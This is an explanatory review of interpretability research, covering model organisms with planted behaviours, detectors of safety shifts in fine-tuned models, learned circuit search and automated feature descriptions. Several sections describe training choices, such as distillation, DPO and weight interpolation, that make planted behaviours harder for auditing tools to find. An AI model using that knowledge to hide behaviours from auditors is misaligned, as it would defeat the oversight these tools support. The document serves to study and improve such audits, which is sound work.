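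Narrow fine-tuning left traces in the model, but broad fine-tuning of the kind used to make chatbots left few or none. A tool trained only on narrow fine-tunes could therefore learn to rely on a constant signal that natural behaviours lack. Testing it on more narrow fine-tunes wouldn't reveal this shortcut, because they contain the same signal.

Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces substantially, even with only one unrelated document for every ten about the planted subject. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer did well on average. But the added text also made the training less effective at instilling the planted facts, especially in the Llama model, so the traces may have weakened partly because the planted behaviour was weaker.

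### The Model Organism Lottery

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a *model organism*. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested whether such models are equally easy to interpret when they show a behaviour equally strongly but were trained differently (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026). They trained 61 models to show one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military.

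Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods. Six added the behaviour to a finished model, using conversations, documents or DPO, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh inserted the behaviour into the data for the DPO stage of the model's original training, to imitate more closely how a behaviour might arise naturally. Within each group, they adjusted the training until nearly all the models showed the behaviour about equally often.

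Even so, the models differed widely in how easily interpretability tools could identify the behaviour. It was usually among the hardest to identify with activation oracles and steering when it had been inserted into the model's original training. Otherwise, which training methods made it hardest to identify depended on the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Using different training data for the submarine behaviour also made it harder to identify, though the models showed it just as often. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the results.

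Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect in this study. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, the behaviour became substantially harder to identify in two, became substantially easier in two, and stayed about as easy in four. This weakens Minder and colleagues' advice, although the two studies did not always mix in the same data.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models by *distillation*, in which a student model learns from another model's answers. Each student came from a different model family from its teacher. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in students that showed it about as often, possibly because the original models learned from text in an unnatural style, while the students learned from their teachers' more ordinary answers. The rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for students of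 models trained with DPO.

These figures measure the effect of shift rather than size, since all the models have about a billion parameters. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that models this small probably can't support more sophisticated behaviours, and that the results need repeating in larger models with behaviours relevant to safety. The traces that Minder and colleagues found in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the differences between AuditBench's 70-billion-parameter models, suggest that larger models have the problem too. But the drop may be larger or smaller than 2.5-fold in those models.

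Many of the tests also gave the tools the model from before the behaviour was planted, and having it for comparison generally made the task easier. An auditor who suspects that a behaviour arose during a frontier model's main training may have no earlier version that lacks the behaviour.

### More realistic test models

One response is to build better model organisms. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that developers usually check only whether the planted behaviour appears. They propose three criteria:

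- The model shows the behaviour when it should, and not when the trigger is absent.
- It keeps the base model's knowledge and ability to hold a conversation.
- Its written reasoning and activations resemble the base model's on unrelated tasks.

Wang and colleagues recommend planting behaviours with DPO instead of ordinary fine-tuning, then moving the weights part of the way back towards the base model:

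W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

where W₀ is the base model's weights, W₁ is the fine-tuned model's and q is between 0 and 1. They tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to recommend more aggressive medical treatment for younger patients. At q = 0.8, it showed the bias as often as before. At 0.6 or below, it no longer showed the bias often enough. Moving towards the base model also restored most of the medical accuracy lost in training.

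They advise against adding chat data. In all six of their comparisons, it made the model's reasoning easier to distinguish from the base model's, because the model picked up habits such as bulleted lists. Even without the chat data, their models' activations showed almost no trace of the planted bias, so the extra data had little to remove. Minder and colleagues had mixed in ordinary web text to remove strong traces from models trained on documents, so each recommendation may be right for the models it came from.

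Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the Lottery's models with the *logit lens*, which shows which words an intermediate activation favours as the model's next output. The lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This complicates the idea that planted behaviours are too easy to find, because clumsy training can also damage a model in ways that hide the behaviour from a tool.

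The relationship was not consistent in Wang and colleagues' own medical models. When the planted bias concerned race, a similar tool revealed more in models that had kept more medical accuracy. When it concerned gender, the tool revealed less in models that had kept more conversational ability. So nobody can yet predict a tool's score on natural behaviours by applying a standard correction to its score on planted ones. Wang and colleagues note that these are only correlations, and that a developer could satisfy their measures without making a model realistic.

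### Learning from side effects

Another response is to stop choosing the behaviour in advance. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Many such models are made for ordinary purposes, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless.

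To get labels, they gave every model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5 for how far it complied, and the labels were based on how each category's average differed from the base model's. If the average for fraud rose enough, for example, the model was labelled riskier in that category. They then trained introspection adapters to report these changes.

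They also designed a new type of adapter. At each layer, a standard introspection adapter takes the layer's input, while the new one takes the base model's output and, separately, the change that fine-tuning makes to that output. This lets it respond to the change directly.

In the hardest test, both the models and the categories were absent from training. Yoshida and colleagues also kept all models from the same uploader together, so that near-copies couldn't appear on both sides of the split. They averaged two measures of accuracy over both base models and over coarse and fine labels:

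| Method | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| New adapter | 41.3 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 36.8 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 35.3 |
| Always giving the most common training label | 33.7 |

The standard adapter, the kind that did well on planted behaviours, was barely better than always giving the same answer. The new adapter did better, but most of its advantage came from Qwen. It correctly predicted whether a Qwen model had become safer, riskier or neither 56.3% of the time, compared with 48.4% for always guessing the most common label. For Gemma, the figures were 51.9% and 51.0%.

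Unlike probes, adapters can also describe a change more fully. Both types of adapter produced much better reports than the fine-tuned models did without one, though the reports were less accurate for unfamiliar categories.

This is a more realistic test than AuditBench, but some uploaders may have weakened their models' safety on purpose, so the behaviours it tests aren't necessarily all unplanted. The question also includes the category, so the adapter never has to discover what kind of behaviour to look for. The labels come from running safety tests on every model, so this method can supply training answers only for behaviours that somebody already knows how to test for.

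## Can a search procedure learned on a small model find circuits in a larger one?

A search policy's reward comes from running the target model, so a developer could train the policy directly on a large model, or train it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. No one seems to have published a test of transferring a policy this way. Khadka trained and tested MechRL, the clearest example of a learned search policy, only on GPT-2 small.

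### Circuit search as a series of cuts

Khadka treats GPT-2 small as a graph with 158 nodes: its attention heads, its MLPs, the token input and the output scores. An edge carries one node's output to a later node's input, and each head has three separate inputs. The policy can't choose among all 32,000 or so edges, so Khadka first ranks them with EAP-IG, an attribution method that uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters to a behaviour. The policy starts from the top 3,000.

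At each step, the policy receives four kinds of information:

- each edge's estimated importance, and the layers and types of the components it connects;
- each component's layer and type, and the number and total importance of the edges leaving it;
- which edges are still in place;
- six measures of progress, such as the current faithfulness and the share of edges left.

It then stops, cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or cuts every remaining edge out of one component. Cuts are permanent. After each one, a forward pass of GPT-2 small gives the new faithfulness score, f, which is 1 for a perfect circuit. The policy's reward is the change in

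Φ = (1 − k/3000) − 5 · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left and τ is the faithfulness of the full list of 3,000. Cutting 30 edges raises the first term by 0.01. If the same cut takes f from τ to 0.02 below it, the second term falls by 0.10 and the reward is −0.09. The policy should therefore learn to cut as much as it can while staying close to the target.

Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours at once. These were four versions each of three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, continuing a range of years, and documenting a function's arguments in order.

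### One behaviour from start to finish

Khadka kept seven other behaviours out of training. One is completing "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is" with "true". The list of 3,000 edges for this behaviour has a faithfulness of 0.93.

Khadka ran the policy several times without further training and kept the most faithful circuit, which had 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.826. Its Φ is about 0.61 − 0.52 = 0.09. Making no cuts gives a Φ of 0, so the policy had barely improved on that by its own measure. After brief extra training on this behaviour alone, the policy found a circuit with 290 edges and a faithfulness of 0.92, which raises Φ to about 0.85.

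Khadka then checked in three ways whether the 1,175-edge circuit was genuine. It contained all five components that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Removing it from the full model reduced faithfulness to 0.04, so the behaviour depends on it (necessity). Replacing it with a random set of 1,175 edges gave a score of 0.00, so the choice of edges matters as well as their number (specificity).

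ACDC removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. It found a circuit for the same behaviour with only 108 edges and a faithfulness of 0.93.

### Results on all seven unseen behaviours

The table gives the number of edges in each circuit. For ACDC and attribution, this is the number in the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9.

| Behaviour | Policy without extra training | Policy with extra training | ACDC | Attribution | Known components in the first circuit |
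|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 628 | 390 | 67 | 100 | 7 of 7 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 440 | 163 | 700 | 11 of 12 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 | 103 | 100 | 7 of 8 |
| Matching statements | 1,175 | 290 | 108 | None found | 5 of 5 |
| Opposite statements | 779 | 700 | 155 | 2,000 | 9 of 9 |
| Capital cities | 753 | 650 | None found | 3,000 | No published list |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 | 217 | 2,000 | 3 of 3 |

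The policy's circuits for the last four behaviours scored 0.83 to 0.87 without extra training. After extra training, every circuit scored at least 0.9 except the one for capital cities, which scored 0.89.

The policy learned something reusable. Khadka trained new policies from scratch on each behaviour for more than twice as long as the extra training, and their circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times larger. The original policy also improved on the ranking it started from. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuit was at least as faithful as one made from the same number of top-ranked edges.

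The evidence that it found the right mechanisms is weaker. It found 42 of 44 known components, but that score doesn't penalise a circuit for including others, and several hundred edges can touch a large share of a model with only 156 heads and MLPs. Large circuits also make the necessity test easier to pass, since removing more of the model is more likely to destroy the behaviour. A random set of edges is a weak baseline because it will seldom form a working path from input to output.

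Attribution takes far less computation than either ACDC or the policy, and it finds small circuits when a few edges account for most of the behavior. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports attribution searches on six models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each taking 86 to 366 seconds. At that speed, there is little need for a reusable policy unless it finds better circuits.

### What would change in a larger model

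Khadka's network applies the same weights to every edge and every component, so it could accept a larger graph without being rebuilt. One obstacle is the size of the graph. Almost every component can send information to every later one, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has 1,188 heads and MLPs, about 7.6 times as many as GPT-2 small. Counted the same way, it has about 2 million edges, 62 times as many as GPT-2 small. Cutting them 30 at a time would take about 67,000 steps, but Khadka's policy is limited to 150.

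A shorter candidate list would avoid this, but the policy can only find a circuit that is on the list. A list of 3,000 edges covers about 9% of the total in GPT-2 small but would cover 0.15% in Qwen3-8B. Even in GPT-2 small, the list was too short for continuing a repeated sequence, a well-known behaviour that needed about 16,000 edges and that Khadka left out.

The policy may also have learned facts specific to GPT-2 small, such as which layers tend to matter. Testing it on new behaviours in the same model would not reveal this. The Pythia research described earlier found that models of different sizes used similar steps, but often in different places.

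*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) comes closer to a test across models. Tan, Maynard and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict whether each edge belongs to a circuit. They developed it on 25 model-task pairs and tested it on 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946, so a learned method can find circuits in models it has not seen.

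But all these models were small transformers trained to follow known circuits, mostly from InterpBench. A method fitted separately to each test case did equally well, with a median of 0.950. When Tan and colleagues stopped the network from passing information between edges, its score fell only to 0.926, so most of its accuracy came from measurements of individual edges. They leave larger, ordinary models to future work. They also cite two 2026 papers about circuits across models, by Shao and colleagues and by Thasarathan and colleagues. Transferring a finished circuit is a different problem from transferring the procedure that found it, though progress on one might help with the other.

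### Learning where to intervene

Other researchers have trained search tools directly on larger models. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find where Llama 3 8B stores a concept. For example, the network receives the description "the country of a city" and two prompts, "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It chooses a token in each prompt and a set of directions in the activations at one layer. If copying the values along those directions from "Paris" to the last token of "Vienna" makes Llama answer "France", that is evidence that the network has found where Llama represents the country.

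The training answers are facts such as which country a city is in, so they are available for a target model of any size. A good tool should change the chosen attribute and leave others unchanged, such as the city's language. HyperDAS averaged 84.7% on these two requirements, compared with 76.0% for an earlier method that always intervened on the last token of the name.

A tool this flexible can also get a high score without finding the concept. HyperDAS could have compared the attribute it was asked to change with the one the prompt asked about, then intervened only when they matched. Sun and colleagues hid part of the prompt from it to prevent this. They also had to stop it from blending activations from many tokens. One version that blended them scored about 94% during training but failed completely when it had to pair single tokens.

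Much of the final version's advantage may come from finding effective places to change the output, which are not necessarily where the model stores the concept. In late layers, it often intervened on punctuation in prompts written as computer data, where nobody had previously found such attributes. It also usually read an attribute from the last token of a name but wrote it to the second-last. Sun and colleagues point out that a concept's location should be the same for reading and writing. When they built this requirement into the tool, its average fell to 76.9%, almost the same as the earlier method's.

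### Policies trained on Qwen3 models

In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained search policies on models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The policies choose among whole attention heads and MLPs to avoid searching over millions of edges. A policy starts with the full model, adds or removes one component at a time, and succeeds if the final circuit's faithfulness is at least 0.8.

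They wanted to find several circuits for each behaviour, since more than one may be correct. Rewarding every success equally would favour large circuits, and penalising size would favour only the smallest, so they reward a batch of circuits together. Each successful circuit gets credit for itself and for every larger set that contains it, except sets already covered by another success in the batch. Duplicates get no credit, and neither do circuits that contain a smaller successful one.

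In Qwen3-1.7B, one policy trained on multiple-choice questions from ten school and professional subjects found an average of 8.9 circuits per subject. Removing any single component from one of these circuits made it fail the test.

Tsui and colleagues searched Qwen3-8B in three stages. They looked first for circuits that handled a broad family of tasks, such as arithmetic, then searched within those circuits for ones that handled narrower tasks, such as addition. They found circuits for some tasks involving knowledge, arithmetic and sequences such as days of the week. When they kept only the components found for one task, the model averaged 86% accuracy on that task and 8% on tasks from other families.

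Tsui and colleagues found no circuits for grammar, including subject–verb agreement. Khadka's policy had found 11 of 12 known components for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The two methods differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of model size. Tsui and colleagues also trained for only eight updates per stage, and they note that small grammar circuits may still exist. But the result shows that success on a behaviour in a small model doesn't guarantee finding a circuit for it in a larger one.

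Tsui and colleagues trained a new policy for the larger model rather than reusing the smaller model's policy. Each policy's input and output layers fit only a model with a specific number of components, so neither policy could run on the other model without changes.

### Circuits depend on the prompts used to find them

The circuits from Qwen3-1.7B also did much worse on new questions. Tsui and colleagues found them using 12 questions per subject, on which every circuit had a faithfulness of at least 0.8. On 24 other questions from the same subjects, their faithfulness averaged 0.38. ACDC's circuits did little better, at 0.42, so the problem isn't specific to learned policies.

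Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote different versions of the same task, such as by changing the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and found a circuit for each version. They then tested pairs of circuits on each other's prompts, using GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In 43 of the 136 pairs, both circuits worked about as well on the other version's prompts as that version's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two did.

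One task was to recall which object was in a given box. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a circuit found using questions about the first object mentioned had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

A circuit can also score well when it combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model using an equal mixture of addition and box questions. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all the edges in the combined circuit were also in at least one of the separate circuits.

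Training a policy to maximise faithfulness would not reward it for separating the different ways a model does a task. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping prompts by which edges seem to matter for each, then searching within each group. Prompts could also be grouped this way before a learned search, but Khadka gave the policy only twenty pairs of prompts for each behaviour, all built from one template. Such narrow data may give a clean circuit while missing other ways the model does the task.

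### Components can compensate for one another

Searches can also go wrong because a model's components interact. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, the main heads copy the right name, and backup heads take over if researchers disable the main ones. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) disabled each group and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. The drop was 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups, which makes the backups look more important. When they also stopped other components from compensating, disabling the main heads had the larger effect, a drop of 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

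This matters for Khadka's candidate list because attribution scores edges one at a time. A list containing 9% of all edges may include the important ones even if attribution scores them too low. A list containing 0.15% of a larger model's edges would be much more likely to miss important ones.

Components can also interfere with each other. When Tsui and colleagues added random components to circuits that had passed their test, the enlarged circuits failed 83% of the time on Qwen3-1.7B and 56% of the time on Qwen3-8B. Their reward is based on the assumption that adding components does no harm, so it may credit larger circuits that don't work.

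Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose a stricter test of specificity than Khadka's, which uses random edges. They remove a circuit and subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the intended one. On four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the circuits found by one version of EAP-IG disrupted the intended task about as much as removing the best methods' circuits. But on three tasks the score was negative because removing the circuits damaged other tasks more on average, which Khadka's test could not have detected.

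Their own method learns which sets of heads matter together, starting from scratch for each model and task. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took at most 16 minutes per task, whereas testing every head separately took 97 minutes on the slowest task. Its best settings varied between models. Preventing all later heads from compensating during the search gave worse circuits on every measure for GPT-2 small and Llama. For Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but less faithful. A developer who tuned this setting on GPT-2 small would have left it off and missed the gain in specificity on Qwen.

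## Do automated descriptions of features hold up as models grow?

A circuit search identifies components without showing what each one represents. Automated labellers can describe components in a model of any size, but some of the usual scores for those descriptions are nearly as high for untrained networks.

### How a description gets its score

In the standard method, one model describes a feature from the texts that most activate it, and a second model uses only that description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. In 2023, OpenAI ran 50,000 texts through the model it was studying and based each description on the 20 that most activated the feature.

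The additional texts usually include some that strongly activate the feature and some chosen at random. Most features are rarely active, so random texts alone would include few that activate the feature.

A description can score well on such a mixture and still be too broad. For example, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built an artificial feature that responds to road transport. It takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the second model predicts 1 for every word that fits the description and 0 for every other word:

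| Word | Real activity | Prediction from "transport" | Prediction from "road vehicles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Bus | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Motorcycle | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, tree, house, lion, television | About 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat, airplane, helicopter, submarine | About 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both descriptions score about 1.00 on the first eight words, which resemble the usual mixture. Adding the last four leaves "road vehicles" at about 1.00 but lowers "transport" to 0.49. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) includes random text to penalise broad descriptions. That would lower the score of a description as broad as "nouns", but random text seldom contains the near misses needed to penalise "transport". One of OpenAI's researchers also noticed that the company's descriptions were too broad.

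Predicting activity token by token takes a lot of computation, so many researchers now use yes-or-no tests. In *detection*, a model uses the description to decide whether each passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, the model decides whether marked tokens in each passage fit the description. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), detection and the use of open models cut the cost of scoring about 150-fold.

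### Lower scores for larger models

Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores of OpenAI's automated neuron descriptions "plummet" as the model being described grows. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the average score was 0.151. Scores rose only slowly as the model writing the descriptions grew, and even GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's.

OpenAI's suggested explanation was that later layers are harder to describe, and its scores did fall with depth. But depth is not a complete explanation, because Choi and colleagues found that average scores in a 32-layer Llama model fell until layer 11 and then rose again.

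Single neurons may also have been the wrong thing to describe. OpenAI searched layer 10's activations for directions that were easier to describe, and these scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. However, the search chose directions for their scores, so some of this improvement was guaranteed.

The scores are also hard to interpret. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) re-examined 400 of OpenAI's neurons. For each neuron, the files list the five most strongly activating passages first. A rule that used only this order, ignoring the text and the description, had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 may not have used the order, but a score this high is possible without a description.

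### Training a labeller on its best guesses

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, trained GPT-4o-mini to describe neurons by fine-tuning it on the descriptions that had scored best. GPT-4o-mini first wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, using different selections of the texts that most activated the neuron. A smaller model, fine-tuned to predict a neuron's activity from a description, then scored them all.

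Candidate descriptions of the same neuron varied widely in score. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. Choi and colleagues estimate that the original GPT-4o-mini would need 150 attempts per neuron to match the best of 50 attempts by the trained version.

They used the trained labeller to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for about $21,000. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the best descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and it did slightly better still.

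On 100 neurons, the trained GPT-4o-mini's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55 when a fine-tuned model used them to predict the neurons' activity. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without special training made the predictions, the same descriptions scored 0.38 and 0.34. GPT-4o-mini still scored higher than the expert, but the scores depended heavily on which model made the predictions. The 0.61 therefore can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.151, and it isn't evidence that larger models have become easy to describe. Choi and colleagues also warn that their fine-tuned predictor could learn to reward descriptions that make little sense to people.

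They described neurons in only this one Llama model, so their results don't show how well the method works on larger ones. The descriptions also cover mainly the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. Choi and colleagues found that some of the model's behaviour depends on weaker activity, and that "bible" neurons were sometimes active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Functions with a known answer

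Researchers know in advance what a correct description of an artificial feature should contain. FIND has more than 2,000 artificial functions. Some do arithmetic or rearrange strings, and others respond to a concept or look up a fact. Some have an exception, such as a function that gives a country's capital unless the country is in Asia.

Schwettmann and colleagues had language models describe functions by choosing inputs, observing the outputs and revising their hypotheses. The best of these agents, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often captured a function's general behaviour but missed local details such as exceptions. Newer models would presumably do better.

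The results also depended on how strict the grading was. For string functions, GPT-4's written descriptions passed 82% of the time, but its code reproduced the function's outputs only 23% of the time. A written description passed if another model could use it to pick the matching example out of three, which may be possible even with a vague description.

GPT-4's success rate on functions that respond to concepts rose from 56% to 89% when it started with a list containing two relevant words. Without the list, agents tended to try common words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds only to arachnids. A labeller for a real model has the same problem if none of its texts activate a rare feature.

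Success on FIND is weak evidence of success on real neurons. Each FIND function has an intended description that fits in a sentence or two, while OpenAI points out that a neuron's behaviour may be too complex for any short description. Another labelling method, described by Atkinson and Feucht, identified 88% of artificial functions correctly, but its scores on features of BERT, a real language model, got worse in later layers. Failure on FIND is more informative, because a labeller that misses an exception in a simple function will probably miss one in a neuron too.

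### Models trained to explain themselves

The labellers described so far read text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained labellers that take a feature's direction as input, as activation oracles do with activations. The features came from sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, and the labels were existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores machine-written descriptions.

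The labeller takes the direction in place of a word and learns to write the matching description. If the labeller and target have different activations, a linear map converts between them. The researchers tested each labeller on features left out of training, then on two kinds of input it had not trained on: whole activations, and differences between the activations for two similar sentences. The table gives the correlation between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100.

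| Labeller | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same model as the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map starting from random values | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map fitted beforehand | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

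The target and its close relative did best overall, and a different model did worse as a labeller despite being nearly nine times larger. With a well-fitted map, this 70-billion-parameter model matched the target on new features but did far worse on the other two tests. A developer who tested only on new features would have concluded that the choice of labeller hardly mattered. The larger model was trained only through a LoRA adapter, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the 8-billion-parameter model did just as well when trained that way.

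Self-explanation also needed fewer examples. With about 1,000 labelled features per layer (roughly 32,000 in total, or 0.8% of those available), the Llama labeller reached 71% of its final score. With the same number, Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

Li and colleagues call this advantage *privileged access*, and they looked for it in two other tasks. In one, they ran a model on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The labeller had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become. Llama predicted its own results correctly 48.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% when Qwen predicted them. For Qwen's results, Qwen was correct 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

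Much of this advantage may not come from reading activations. When Li and colleagues left the replacement activation out of the labeller's input, Llama's accuracy on itself fell only to 45.2% and Qwen's to 59.9%. Each was still more accurate on itself than the other model was, perhaps because it could already predict how it would complete such sentences.

The third task was to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the model's answer, and to what. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 33.1% of the time, while Llama predicted its own correctly only 18.2% of the time, so a model's greater ability can outweigh another's privileged access to itself. Similarly, the best labeller for Gemma 2 9B's features was its chat-trained version rather than Gemma itself.

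### What this means for a small labeller and a large target

Li and colleagues' results are discouraging for using a small model to label a larger one by reading its directions, although they did not test this setup. The small model would have to interpret unfamiliar activations and would probably be less capable as well. A map from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the 8-billion one would also have to compress 8,192 numbers into 4,096, losing at least half of the independent directions.

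One alternative is to retrain the large model to label its own features. This requires a manageable number of labels, which an automated pipeline can produce for a model of any size.

Labellers that read text, like Transluce's, don't have the problem of unfamiliar activations, because the passages and marks they work from look much the same whatever model produced them. A small labeller could still fail if it doesn't recognise the concept the passages share.

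Both kinds can inherit errors from their training labels. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that a judge had rated as completely unlike the Neuronpedia label, and found that only 27% were real failures by the labeller. Most of the other mismatches came from bad labels, inconsistent judging or features that were rarely active. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia's label described technical terms and computational processes, but the trained labeller correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

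A labeller learns what most labels for similar features have in common, so it can correct mistakes like this if they are scattered, but not if they are consistent. For example, if Neuronpedia's descriptions are usually too broad, the labeller will learn to write broad descriptions.

The score might not reveal this either. On new features, the trained labeller scored 45.1 and the Neuronpedia labels scored 43.3, but Li and colleagues had also used Neuronpedia labels to train the model that predicts activity. That model could have learned to treat a broad label as a narrower one, so descriptions that would mislead a person could still score well.

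### High scores for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good scores for feature descriptions show that a network has learned anything in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. They then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and score the descriptions by fuzzing.

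In many cases, features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrower in the larger ones. Scores rose with model size for both trained and random networks, perhaps because the larger autoencoders had more specific features, so a rising score doesn't prove that descriptions hold up as models grow. OpenAI's scores had fallen with model size, but it had described neurons and used a different score.

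Descriptions of a random network's features can be accurate. Even with random weights, a network passes on information about which token it received, and many of its features respond to only one or a few tokens, so a labeller can describe them correctly by naming those tokens. Heap and colleagues could still distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. This number increased in the later layers of trained networks but not in those of random ones.

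Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models, and other measures do detect a difference between trained and random models. *SAEBench* (2025) compared autoencoders for trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. Those for the trained model did significantly better on most tests based on known labels, but those for the random model scored higher on one test of whether features could be altered selectively. Earlier researchers had found that description scores clearly separated trained from random networks with one layer, which is consistent with the larger gap in Heap and colleagues' smallest models.

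In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made the autoencoder partly random. They either fixed some of its parts at random values or let its directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. But the limit on movement was loose enough to allow a good deal of learning, so calling that version random would overstate the result.

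They also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. A labeller could correctly describe every feature in such an autoencoder and still leave out most of what the model represents, including the rare features that a safety auditor may care about most.

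Chen found a more basic problem with the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, which is that the answer can often be predicted from the number of marked tokens, without the feature's description. In the tests for GPT-2 small, passages on which a feature was inactive had 3.6 marked tokens on average, while those on which it was active had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, was 96.9% accurate, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions. On 500 other features, a version of the rule without that extra information was also more accurate than the language models, by 90.2% to 84.4%, but the result for a Gemma model was inconclusive.

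Chen did not find that these clues had made published rankings of features wrong. The descriptions also contained real information. On passages without the clues, a scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it had the right descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. The test covered 49 features of GPT-2 small, so it doesn't show how much descriptions would improve predictions for a larger model's features.

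## How can such a tool be audited before anyone relies on it?

Even without the right answers for a large model's natural behaviour, an auditor can rule out known ways in which a useless tool can look good:

1. Write down the claim and the intended use, so that evidence for one claim doesn't pass as evidence for another.
2. Run baselines that can't get the answer from the target's internals. These expose a tool that relies on the text or on its own knowledge.
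3. Test the tool on larger models, other families and other behaviours than it was trained on. This exposes shortcuts and failures of transfer.
4. Use the tool's explanations to predict what the target will do. This exposes explanations that sound right but are false.
5. Calculate how high the error rate could be, given the number of independent cases. This exposes good scores that rest on too little evidence.
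6. Check whether the tool's confidence means anything, to catch confident errors.

### A claim that can fail

A testable claim about the tool specifies the target model, the kind of behaviour, the acceptable error rates, and whether developers transferred the tool unchanged or retrained it. "The tool works on large models" is too vague to test. The intended use determines which errors matter most. A tool that helps people choose which transcripts to read can raise many false alarms and still save time, but one that helps clear a model for release must miss very little.

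*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating what is being explained, which explanations are allowed and how to measure their error. It also warns against measuring something other than what is claimed, for example by treating a probe's ability to detect a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

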